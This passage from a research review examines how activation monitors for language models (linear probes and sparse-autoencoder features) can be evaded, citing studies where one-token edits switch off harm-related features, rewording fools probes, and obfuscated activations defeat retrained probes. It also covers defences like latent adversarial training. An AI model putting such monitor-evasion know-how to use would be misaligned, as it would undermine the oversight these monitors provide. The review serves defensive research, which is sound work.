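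If superposition is the main cause, the effect of scale depends on whether the number of features (M) grows faster than the width of the residual stream (d). Doubling both the width and the depth of a language model multiplies its parameters by about eight. If the number of features grew in proportion to width, M/d and the attacker's reach would stay constant. If it grew in proportion to parameters, M/d would quadruple and the reach would double. If the training data contained a limited number of features worth learning, M/d would eventually fall, and larger models would be easier to monitor.

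The nominal width may also be the wrong value for d. Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in an image classifier with a width of 384. The number of dimensions that accounted for most of the variation in its activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between overlaps and attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A model could become wider without spreading its features over many more dimensions, as the width-scaling experiment on language models also suggested.

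If shortcuts in the training data are the main cause, a larger model could help or hurt. The two-coordinate probe described earlier caught 9% of reworded harmful requests. If a larger model represents intent more cleanly, so that the standard deviation of h₁ falls from 1 to 0.5, but represents phrasing as before, the fit gives both coordinates equal weight and the probe catches 50% of reworded requests. If the larger model also represents phrasing more cleanly, with its standard deviation falling from 0.5 to 0.25, the weights return to a ratio of 1 to 4. Accuracy on ordinary examples then rises to nearly 100%, but the probe catches only 0.4% of reworded requests.

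The limited evidence does not suggest that increasing model size solves the problem. In tests by Wang and colleagues, probes on the larger Gemma and Llama models did worse on new harmful prompts than probes on the smaller ones. Probe performance on the Qwen models showed no steady trend with size.

| Monitored model | Harmful prompts caught, HarmBench | Harmful prompts caught, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
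| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 10.5% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 21.0% | 36.2% |

These figures are for probes fitted on the better of the two harmful training sets. With the other set, no probe caught more than about 15%. Such narrow training data make this a harsh test. The test prompts also came from other collections rather than from an attacker, so the table is better evidence about whether probes rely on shortcuts than about how robust they are to deliberate rewording.

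Bugs of the kind Nakkiran described probably cause more trouble at larger widths, at least if the training set stays the same size. A linear probe with at least as many weights as training examples can usually fit any labels, including wrong ones. A few thousand examples aren't enough to prevent this at a width of 4,096, so a developer who moves to a wider model may need more examples or a stronger penalty on large weights to keep the problem from growing.

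Counting the features in each model would test the superposition account most directly, but it requires knowing what all the features are. A more practical experiment would compare how far rewording can move a probe's score. It would need a family of models that differ only in size, the same probe training set for each, and a collection of harmful requests with rewordings that people have confirmed are still harmful. The quantity to compare is

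(average drop in score under the worst rewording) / (average gap between the original score and the threshold)

For the original two-coordinate probe, the ratio is 8/5, or 1.6, and any ratio above 1 means the average harmful request can get through. A steady fall in the ratio as models grew would be good evidence that larger models make probes harder to fool with text. Refitting the probes on examples with balanced phrasing would help separate the causes. Any part of the ratio that disappeared would have come from shortcuts, and any part that shrank with more training examples of the same kind would have come from overfitting. Overlap between features would be the most likely cause of the rest.

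## Do sparse-autoencoder monitors share the weakness?

Monitors built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) probably share the weakness. A small change to a text can switch many SAE features on or off, and probes fitted on SAE features usually do worse than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data. This is disappointing because SAEs are meant to undo superposition, a suspected cause of fragile probes. But most of the evidence is about the features a monitor would use, and much less comes from attacks on a monitor tuned to detect harm.

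### From an activation to a few active features

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list. For every feature i in the dictionary, the encoder computes a raw value

uᵢ = eᵢ·h + cᵢ

where h is the activation, and training fits the weights eᵢ and the constant cᵢ. Each raw value therefore has the same form as a linear probe's score. The encoder then sets most of these values to zero. Under the ReLU rule, only negative values become zero. JumpReLU has a learned threshold tᵢ for each feature, and outputs uᵢ if it is above the threshold and zero otherwise. TopK keeps the K largest values.

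The simplest SAE monitor tracks a single named feature. The name usually comes from a language model given the texts that activate the feature most strongly.

The alternative is to fit a probe on many features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ranked features by how much their average strength differed between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted an ordinary classifier to them.

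### Features near their threshold

The toy SAE from the introduction gave the harmful activation (0.6, 0.4, 1.5, 0.9) a strength of 1.0 on a feature for breaking into computers. Suppose that feature's raw value is

u = 0.6h₁ + 0.4h₂ + 0.9h₄ − 0.33

which comes to 1.0, and that its JumpReLU threshold is 0.95. If h₄ falls from 0.9 to 0.84, u falls to 0.946 and the feature's strength drops from 1.0 to zero. The same change lowers the toy linear probe's score only from 1.2 to 1.08, still well above its threshold of 0.5.

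A monitor that flags any request that activates the feature is a linear probe with its boundary at u = 0.95. It is fragile here because this activation has a small margin, not because of the sudden jump. Unlike with an ordinary probe, SAE training chose the direction and boundary to rebuild activations from few features, with no information about which requests are harmful. The developer also can't make the monitor more sensitive, because the feature's strength is zero everywhere below 0.95.

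The jump does matter for a probe on many features. A small enough change to an activation can only slightly move the score of a linear probe directly on that activation. But suppose 20 JumpReLU features are just above thresholds of 1, and each has a weight of 0.5 in the probe. A tiny change that pushes them all below their thresholds lowers the score by 10. With TopK, a feature can switch off while its own raw value stays the same. If K is 2 and the raw values are 3.0, 1.2 and 1.1, raising the last to 1.3 switches off the feature at 1.2.

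Thresholds can also protect a monitor, because perturbations that leave an inactive feature below its threshold don't change that feature's output. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) supports a related benefit of sparsity with proofs and experiments. In the experiments, classifiers built on a sparse projection resisted attacks better than those built on a dense one. However, each component in that work depends on only a few inputs, whereas an SAE has few active features but each one normally depends on every coordinate of the activation. The proofs therefore don't carry over directly.

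### What one changed token does to the features

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) ran the main study of attacks on SAE features, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. Their white-box attacker could replace or add only one token in a short text. They tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion, using SAEs with about 16,000 to 131,000 features. The texts were harmful requests, news headlines, lines from film reviews, and sentences about art and the humanities.

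In the four scenarios, the attacker targets either the whole set of active features or a single feature, and tries either to move away from the original text's features or to imitate those of an unrelated text. The measure for whole sets is overlap, the share of the most active features that two texts have in common. For a single feature, it is how often the attacker switches it on or off.

On harmful requests to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the attacker needed only one token to cut the overlap with the original text from 100% to between 20% and 30%. When the attacker imitated an unrelated text, the overlap with that text nearly doubled from below 30%. The attacker could switch more than 60% of the selected single features, and about 90% when trying to switch them off, which is what someone evading a monitor would want. The only kind of attack that consistently failed was switching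 on the features with the lowest values for the original text. Li and colleagues suspect that many of those features never activate on any text.

The altered texts hardly affected ordinary linear probes. Li and colleagues fitted probes to the models' activations and ran them on 600 altered texts each. The share of harmful requests they missed rose by 2.3 percentage points on the smaller Gemma model, 0.8 on the larger one and not at all on Llama. The activations therefore still contained the information about harm. But this was a static test for the probes, since the attacker had designed the changes to disrupt SAE features. An attacker who targeted the probes would probably have done better, so the comparison doesn't establish that ordinary probes are more robust.

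Unstable features are also not enough to show that a monitor would fail. A monitor could still flag a text that had lost three-quarters of its active features, if the feature for harm was among those that remained. Li and colleagues didn't set an alarm threshold, count false alarms or fit a probe on SAE features. In the main experiments, they chose single features by how active they were, regardless of whether the features were related to harm. In a smaller case study, they switched off features with clear, consistent labels, which is the closest they came to attacking a monitor on a named feature.

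The altered texts are also open to doubt, because one token can carry much of the meaning of a ten-token request. Li and colleagues assumed that a one-token edit changes the meaning only slightly, and checked this with the linear probes and by reading the models' own summaries of some altered texts. These checks are weaker evidence than having people confirm that each altered request is still harmful. Their conclusion that SAE features might be ill-suited to monitoring without further processing seems reasonable as a warning, but it goes beyond what they measured.

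In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) tested something closer to a finished monitor, though without an attacker. They fitted safety classifiers on SAE features from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, set the thresholds, and then changed the prompts in six harmless ways, such as adding an irrelevant sentence or altering the punctuation. Between 4.2% and 9.5% of the decisions changed, which AUROC alone would not have revealed because it stayed above 0.90 throughout.

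Most of the instability came from a few features. The two classifiers used 415 and 862 features, but resetting about 20 of them to their original values reversed roughly 72% of the errors on changed prompts. Prompts with small margins were the most likely to fail, as with any linear classifier. Mei and Ma didn't run ordinary probes on the same prompts, so it isn't clear how much of the instability is specific to SAEs.

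### Accuracy compared with ordinary probes

Even without an attacker, SAE probes rarely beat ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 classification tasks, mostly using Gemma 2 9B, and found that SAE probes did better on only 2.2%. They had expected SAEs to help when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, but found no consistent advantage in any of them.

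Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks against ordinary probes that used only the last token. That figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

SAE probes also generalised worse to test data that differed from the training data. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", an SAE feature labelled as mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't activate on the French phrase. Removing irrelevant features from the probes recovered only a little of the lost accuracy. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the main problem was the relevant features, which covered less than their labels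 suggested.

Such gaps seem to be common. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) examined features of Gemma 3 27B whose labels described a topic or meaning. These features missed the same content up to four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English. They also missed it more often in Serbian's Cyrillic script than in its Latin script, although the words were identical. A monitor that watches one named feature would inherit these gaps, and the feature's label would not reveal them.

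Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the most direct comparison on harmful requests, testing probes on new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999, while single SAE features did much worse. Probes on around 20 SAE features matched the ordinary probe on familiar data but did clearly worse on the new data.

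The team also fitted linear probes to the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. These probes lost only 0.002 AUROC on familiar test data but 0.048 on the new data, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests. Partly because of these results, the team shifted away from basic SAE research.

The ordinary probe did far better here than the harmfulness probes that Wang and colleagues tested, which caught fewer than half of the prompts from other collections. One likely reason is that Smith and colleagues included jailbreaks and harmful-looking prompts that they had made harmless in the training data, and removed differences in format between the harmful and harmless sets. SAE features helped them find one of these differences, that only the harmless set contained questions. Inspecting datasets this way may be the best use of SAEs in monitoring, although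 Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in their own datasets with ordinary probes.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports a similar result for accuracy from a larger test. Fomin collected 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.912 for ordinary probes and 0.838 for SAE probes. Fomin also measured how much the weight on each SAE feature changed when a dataset was left out, and found that 28% to 44% of the top features were shortcuts that depended on particular datasets. So SAE features don't prevent a probe from learning shortcuts, even if they make the shortcuts easier to notice.

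Some of the failures may occur because an SAE's encoder picks features in a single pass. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that both linear probes and SAEs fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when there are more concepts than dimensions. Sparse coding, which runs a search for the best few features for each activation, recovered the concepts in a toy example, but a monitor that used it would need more compute.

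### Does a larger dictionary help?

A developer can enlarge an SAE's dictionary without changing the monitored model, and this could make a monitor either harder or easier to evade. A small dictionary might have one feature for both attacking and defending computers, which a larger one might separate. But a larger dictionary might also split a "cyberattack" feature into features for phishing, password theft and many other kinds of attack. An attacker could then avoid any one of them with a modest change of topic, so the monitor would have to watch them all.

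*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains that splitting can also weaken the signal, because each new feature may carry only a fraction of the original concept. Suppose a concept with a strength of 1.2 is divided equally between two features with thresholds of 0.7. Each has a raw value of 0.6, so neither is active and the concept disappears from the SAE's output.

A related problem is absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one partly replaces it. For example, a "cyberattack" feature might be inactive on phishing requests because the "phishing" feature already includes the cyberattack direction. *SAEBench* (2025) compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features and found that absorption worsened with size for almost every type of SAE. Most types also became worse at isolating a concept in a few features.

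The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and so tends to preserve general features. Its absorption worsened only slightly, and it generally got better at isolating concepts. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes another hierarchical design, which had less splitting and absorption than Matryoshka SAEs at 6,000 features and about as much at 49,000. Splitting also depends on how strongly training penalises active features. In the toy networks of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), the number of features stopped rising as the dictionary grew only if that penalty was strong enough.

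Dictionary size has made little difference to accuracy or stability so far. Kantamneni and colleagues found that increasing it from 16,000 to a million features hardly affected their probes, and Karne found almost the same pattern of overlap between related texts at 16,000 and 262,000. Li and colleagues also measured overlap after a language model had replaced one word with a synonym, without trying to make the change adversarial.

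| Monitored model | Dictionary size | Overlap after one synonym |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 16,000 | 73.4% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 65,000 | 70.9% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 16,000 | 71.5% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 131,000 | 68.7% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 131,000 | 66.2% |

Overlap was slightly lower with larger dictionaries, and on the larger Gemma model with the same dictionary size, but the synonyms never switched any of the individual features the team tracked. A finer dictionary could also lower overlap harmlessly, by replacing one feature with a close neighbour that a probe would treat in much the same way.

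None of these comparisons involves a tuned monitor under attack. Answering the question would require measuring how the attack success rate, at a fixed false-alarm rate, changes as either the dictionary or the monitored model grows. Dictionary size and model size would need to vary separately, because a dictionary of fixed size has fewer features per dimension on a wider model.

### Attempts to make SAEs more stable

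Some recent designs limit how far features can move. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a penalty on the squares of the feature strengths. It proves that if an activation moves by a distance r, the ideal set of feature strengths moves by at most

r / (2√(2λ))

where λ is the size of the penalty. At λ = 0.125, the features can't move further than the activation does, which rules out sudden jumps. The bound applies to the best possible feature strengths, however, and a real encoder only approximates them.

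Another approach adds random noise to the features many times and takes the most common verdict. This can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the verdict. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) tried this with SAE features in an image classifier. With ordinary noise at a moderate level, the method could not guarantee any correct answers, because the noise activated concepts that weren't in the picture. With noise that followed the natural variation in the data, it guaranteed correct answers for 63.8% of pictures. But that guarantee covers only changes that also follow the natural variation, and an attacker's changes might not.

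An SAE can also serve as a defence inside the model. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, so all later layers had to work from it. Across six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, the median success rate of a strong white-box jailbreak attack fell from 55% to 19%. Sparser SAEs blocked more of the attacks designed for the unprotected model. When about 11 features were active, 0.9% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 21.2% when 310 were active.

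A sparser SAE would not necessarily make a better monitor. Saiyed and colleagues measured whether the model produced harmful output, while a monitor has to recognise a harmful request. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that probes were more accurate on SAEs with more active features, so a developer might have to give up some accuracy to gain any robustness from sparsity.

Adversarially training the monitored model may help the SAE slightly. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) found that an SAE's reconstruction error was 2.65% lower on an adversarially trained model than on an ordinary one. That fits Gorton and Lewis's results on image classifiers, but slightly better reconstruction doesn't necessarily make individual features more stable. None of these projects trained the SAE's encoder, or a probe on its features, against attacks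 designed to fool it.

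## What can adversarial training do for a probe?

Adversarial training can make a probe depend less on fragile features, but it can't make those features more robust, because fitting a probe leaves the monitored model unchanged. This is the main technical weakness in the analogy between probes and classifiers. The trends in image and text classifiers come from experiments that trained every weight, so the features could change in response to attacks. A developer who wants a monitor's features to change in this way has to adversarially train the monitored model too. Existing methods for this make models harder to jailbreak, but there is much less evidence that they protect a monitor.

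### Frozen features and whole-network training

Xie and Yuille tried to make a frozen image network robust by retraining its normalisation layers, but its accuracy under attack was 0%. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, ran an experiment even closer to probing. They took two image networks, ViT and Swin, each with either ordinary or adversarial pretraining, then froze each network and adversarially trained a new linear layer on top. This layer amounts to a linear probe with one output per class. For comparison, they also adversarially trained the whole network from the same starting point.

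The table shows accuracy under a ten-step attack that can change each pixel by up to 8/255. Caltech256 is a collection of photographs in about 250 categories.

| Network and task | Probe on ordinary features | Whole network, starting from ordinary features | Probe on robust features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 50.5% | 35.8% |
| Swin, CIFAR-10 | 1.6% | 51.8% | 37.3% |
| ViT, Caltech256 | 0.5% | 25.9% | 48.2% |
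| Swin, Caltech256 | 0.6% | 34.8% | 54.5% |

The probes on ordinary features got almost nothing right, even though they were trained on attacked pictures. Methods that adjusted a small number of weights inside the network did better, with accuracy of up to 48% on CIFAR-10 but below 20% on Caltech256.

More pretraining data didn't help against attacks. Hua and colleagues repeated the test with CLIP, a ViT pretrained on far more images. Its probe correctly classified 74.9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 53.0% for the ImageNet version, but it correctly classified 0.0% of attacked ones.

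Probes trained on robust features inherited most of their robustness from those features. Even when Hua and colleagues fitted the probes only on unaltered pictures, the probes kept more than half of the robust accuracy shown in the last column. Fitting them on attacked pictures added between 7 and 16 percentage points. The inherited protection had limits. On photographs of dog breeds, the adversarially trained probe scored 73.5% at an attack limit of 4/255, higher than every other method that started from a random final layer, but 30.9% at 8/255, lower than most of them. The team suspects this is because the adversarial pretraining had used attacks of up to 4/255.

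Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved a result that explains much of this. For a linear probe, it implies that changing an input from x to x′ can't change the verdict if

‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ < |w·h(x) + b| / ‖w‖₂

The right side is the probe's margin, which fitting can increase. The left side is how far the attack moves the activation, and that depends entirely on the monitored model. (The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the activation may move a long way without approaching the boundary.)

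The left side can also vary a lot between kinds of input. In an adversarially trained ImageNet network, attacks on one set of photographs moved the features by an average of 2.75 and raised the classifier's loss by 0.14. Attacks on small grey pictures of clothing moved the features by an average of 53.2 and raised the loss by 9.4. A language model trained to withstand attacks on one kind of harmful request might likewise give a probe little protection on another kind.

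A user typing prompts has less freedom than these attackers, so the image results are probably too pessimistic for text.

### What the training changes in a linear probe

If a tester edits activations directly, it's possible to work out exactly what adversarial training does to a linear probe. With the threshold again included in b, and y as +1 for harmful examples and −1 for harmless ones, the probe is right when y(w·h + b) is positive. Adding δ changes this number by y(w·δ), so a tester who keeps the size of δ at or below ε can lower it to

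y(w·h + b) − ε‖w‖*

Here ‖w‖* is the dual norm of w, the largest value of w·u over all vectors u of size 1. As in the margin formulas, it equals ‖w‖₂ when the limit is on the total length of δ and ‖w‖₁ when the limit is on each coordinate.

Adversarial training then fits w and b to these worst-case values, for example by minimising the average of

log(1 + exp(−[y(w·h + b) − ε‖w‖*]))

The formula gives the exact effect of the worst change with very little computation, so the defender doesn't have to search for that change, as they would with a deep network. Training balances fit against the size of w, so a weight is worth having only if it improves the scores by more than it helps the attacker.

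Developers already do something close to this. Wu and Wei fit their last-token probe with a penalty on the squared length of w, which also favours small weights. In an image experiment by Nern and colleagues, such a penalty reduced the size of a linear layer's weights from 4.4 to 2.1, and the loss added by an attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46. Explicit adversarial training may therefore add little to a probe that already has a well-chosen penalty.

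Take an activation with one strong but fragile feature and one weak but sturdy one. The sturdy feature, h₁, averages 2 for harmful requests and −2 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 2. The fragile feature, h₂, averages only 0.3 and −0.3, but its standard deviation is 0.1. If both vary independently and normally, h₁ alone gives 84.1% accuracy and h₂ alone gives 99.9%. Ordinary fitting, with the same weighting rule as in the earlier two-coordinate example, gives

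score = h₁ + 60h₂

This probe is right 99.9% of the time without an attack. But a tester who can change each coordinate by 0.4 can shift the score by 0.4 × 61 = 24.4, which is more than the average harmful request's score of 20, so accuracy under attack falls to 24%.

Adversarial training subtracts ε from each average before dividing by the variance, and gives a feature no weight if the difference is negative. For h₂, 0.3 − 0.4 is negative, so the new probe uses only h₁. Its accuracy under attack is 78.8%, but ordinary accuracy falls from 99.9% to 84.1%.

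No other linear probe on these two features does better under that attack, but retraining the model might improve accuracy. If retraining reduced the standard deviation of h₁ from 2 to 0.5, a probe that used only h₁ would be right 99.9% of the time under the same attack.

Reweighting also helps less when the attack is weaker. At a limit of 0.2, adversarial training still gives 22 times as much weight to h₂ as to h₁, but raises accuracy under attack only from 89% to 91%.

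Adversarial training against the wrong attack may not help at all. In the earlier example, where the probe relied mostly on phrasing, each coordinate averaged 1 for one class and −1 for the other, so moving each average ε closer to zero leaves the weights in the same ratio. Training against small edits to each coordinate would therefore leave the probe just as easy to fool by rewording. The developer would need to include reworded requests in the training set, and there is no formula for finding the worst one.

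A more complex probe can draw a curved boundary, but it still has to work with the model's existing activations. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) retrained nonlinear probes on a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model for more than 70 rounds. The probes learned to catch every earlier attack, so they evidently had enough capacity for those, but they still failed against new ones. The researchers saw no clear sign of improvement, though they couldn't rule out that many more rounds would eventually have produced a robust probe. Their attacker also had more control over the model's input than an ordinary user has.

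### How many more examples does robustness take?

Even if robust features exist, a developer may need many more labelled examples to find them. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple case in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Each example is a vector with d coordinates, drawn from a normal distribution around one of two opposite points, θ and −θ. Both points are √d from the origin, so a typical coordinate of θ has size 1. The standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

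In this model, a single labelled example is enough for a linear classifier with at most 1% error on ordinary data. If an attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε, the number of examples needed, n, satisfies

c ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ ε²√d

where c and c′ are constants. (The upper bound holds for ε up to 1/4 and above a minimum that shrinks with width.) For a fixed ε, robust classification therefore takes on the order of √d times as many examples as ordinary classification, apart from the logarithm. The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm, so making attacked copies of the same few examples can't get around it.

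The reason is that an attacker can exploit errors in w that hardly matter on ordinary data. Suppose d is 4,096, each coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. If a probe sets w equal to a single harmful example, w includes that example's noise, which is four times as large as the signal in each coordinate. The effects of this noise mostly cancel on new examples, so the probe is right more than 99.9% of the time.

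An attacker who can change every coordinate by 0.5 can exploit all of those errors at once, which reduces the probe's accuracy to below 1%. Averaging four examples to get w raises accuracy under attack to about 77%, and averaging 16 raises it to nearly 100%.

Schmidt and colleagues saw a similar gap in real image classifiers. A network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 withstood attacks on almost all of its training images, but correctly classified only 47% of attacked test images, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones. On a larger dataset of house-number images, accuracy on unaltered images levelled off with far fewer training examples than accuracy on attacked ones.

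If the √d rule applied to probes, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 would double the ratio of examples needed for robustness to examples needed for ordinary accuracy. A developer who kept the same training set might then get a probe that looked just as accurate on the wider model but was easier to fool.

Two things could offset this. The √d comes from the theorem allowing the noise in each coordinate to grow with width. If the noise stayed at 4 in the example above, 16 examples would still be enough at larger widths. Real activations also vary much more in some directions than in others, so a probe may have far fewer than d important weights to estimate.

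Probes on larger models may need fewer labels. Wu and Wei measured probes' accuracy on models of different sizes and fitted curves to the results. In those curves, the number of labels needed to approach a probe's best accuracy falls with the square root of the model's parameter count. Doubling a model's width and depth multiplies its parameters by about eight, which would cut that number by a factor of about 2.8. Under Schmidt and colleagues' rule, the same change would raise the extra requirement for robustness by a factor of only 1.4. If the two effects multiplied, the larger model would need about half as many labels for a robust probe. This estimate is rough because Wu and Wei measured accuracy without attacks and no one has tested whether the effects combine this way.

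A nonlinear monitor might avoid the extra requirement in special cases. Schmidt and colleagues studied data in which every coordinate is exactly 1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of these values undoes any change smaller than 1, so one training example is enough for a robust classifier, as it is for a standard one. Similar rounding helped on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Activations take a continuous range of values, so they are probably more like CIFAR-10.

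The theorem also doesn't cover attackers limited by the total length of the change, or users who can only reword a prompt. More labeled examples of the usual kind may do little against rewording. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4, tested on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information out of a model. Using more than about a quarter of the available training examples didn't improve the probe, though different examples might have.

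### Training the model to withstand changes to its activations

Latent adversarial training changes the features. It adds harmful vectors to a model's activations during training and adjusts the model's weights until it behaves well despite them. If g is the part of the model after the chosen layer, the objective is

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(h(x; θ) + δ; θ), y) ]

This is Mądry and colleagues' objective, except that the attack perturbs an activation instead of the input. For language models, its main advantage is speed, because approximating the worst δ takes only a few steps.

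In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) trained models against edits to their activations. They hoped this would protect the models from input attacks that the developers hadn't thought of, rather than from attackers who can edit activations. They measured how well each method combined ordinary accuracy with robustness to new attacks. On ImageNet photographs, latent adversarial training improved this combination 68% more than adversarial training on pixels did. For a classifier that detects descriptions of people being injured, which is much closer to a monitor, its advantage over training on input vectors was only 1.1%.

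Adversarial training can also make a model less robust. Casper and colleagues planted hidden triggers in a Llama 2 model, and in some settings both kinds of adversarial training made the model more likely to respond to them.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the inner attacker pushes the model towards a particular harmful answer instead of just making it do worse, and the training teaches the model to refuse anyway. The attacker changes only the activations of the prompt's tokens, at four layers spread through the model, with a separate limit on the change at each layer.

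The table compares the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two retrained versions. One learned to refuse harmful requests by training on ordinary examples, while the other also trained against changes to its input vectors and activations. MMLU tests general knowledge, and the other rows show attack success rates.

| Measure | Original | Refusal training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
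| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Requests reworded by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

The adversarial training took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. On Llama 2, an older method that searches for GCG strings during training took over 700 times as much computation as the adversarial training, and the resulting model was generally no more robust. Adversarial training reduced ordinary performance slightly, by 2.5 points on MMLU. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak their Llama 3 model by hand, though they found it relatively difficult.

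These scores measure what the model writes, and a probe may not share the benefit. If the training adds δ at layer 16, the later layers can learn to cancel it, but a probe that reads layer 16 gets the changed activation before they do. That probe benefits only if training also moves harmful and harmless activations further apart at layer 16, which the objective doesn't directly require. A probe on a later layer is more likely to benefit, because the layers in between may have cancelled part of δ.

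The direct evidence is discouraging. Bailey and colleagues fitted monitors on a model that Sheshadri and colleagues had adversarially trained, and found that an attacker could still fool the monitors.

They also trained the model to help a probe, keeping a linear probe fixed and adjusting the model's weights until the probe recognised harmful requests despite the attacks. An attacker then needed 64 times as many steps to evade the probe completely (16,384 instead of 256), which took about ten hours on one processor instead of ten minutes. The attacker also got harmful answers only 35% of the time, down from 95%. This is a good reason to adjust the model as well as the probe, even though the probe still failed when the attacker took enough steps.

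### Successors and their costs

Much of the later work changes the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, instead of activations deeper in the model. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) credits Xhonneux and colleagues with showing in 2024 that this protects models against text attacks with a small fraction of the compute used before. MixAT (2025) also trains on some real text attacks, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it takes about as long to run as methods that only change the input vectors.

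These methods usually combine two losses. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes an adversarial loss that trains the model to answer harmlessly under attack, and a utility loss that keeps it useful on normal instructions. Without the utility loss, a model could score well by refusing everything.

Researchers have also continued to use the latent version. A typical setup, described in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), takes 16 steps to find each harmful vector, keeps the vector's length below 6, and trains the model for 500 steps. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies the method to statements about personality. The added vectors push the model to agree with an undesirable statement, and the training teaches it to keep disagreeing.

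*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant that takes less compute. It adds random vectors at the most vulnerable layers for 20 training steps, then blends the trained model with the original to preserve ordinary performance. Random changes do much less damage to a linear probe than worst-case ones, so this variant seems unlikely to help a monitor against a determined attacker.

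More recently, *SecPO* (2026) tested six versions of training on input vectors to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ignore instructions planted in documents. None gave a better balance of security and usefulness than training on a fixed set of text attacks. In one version, doubling the inner attacker's steps from five to ten reduced the attack success rate from 3.3% to 2.2%. But accuracy fell from 45.2% to 25.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 83.0% to 69.7% on school mathematics problems. Developers therefore can't count on a loss as small as the one in Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama 3 model.

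A theoretical result from the same month is more encouraging. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified language model adversarially trained on many tasks much like those of Schmidt and colleagues. Given only ordinary labelled examples of a new task from the same family, the model approaches the best possible accuracy under attack if it is deep enough. If anything similar held for real models, a developer could adversarially train a model once and then fit many robust monitors on ordinary labels. Hua and colleagues' probes on robust image features behaved partly like this. But real requests for help with cyberattacks or fraud differ much more from one another than the tasks in the theorem do.

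### Evidence across model sizes

No published study appears to have adversarially trained activation monitors at several model sizes. Howe and colleagues varied size but trained whole networks, and Wu and Wei fitted probes on 20 models using ordinary labels. Bailey and colleagues did their adversarial training on an 8-billion-parameter model and left the effect of size to future work. Casper, Sheshadri and their colleagues adversarially trained language models with at most 8 billion parameters.

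The CLIP result is the closest available hint, and it gives no reason to expect that additional ordinary pretraining will make a model's features robust enough for a probe. But CLIP differed from the other ViT in its training data rather than its size, so the effect of model size on an adversarially trained probe remains unmeasured.

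## How can the effort needed to defeat a monitor be measured?

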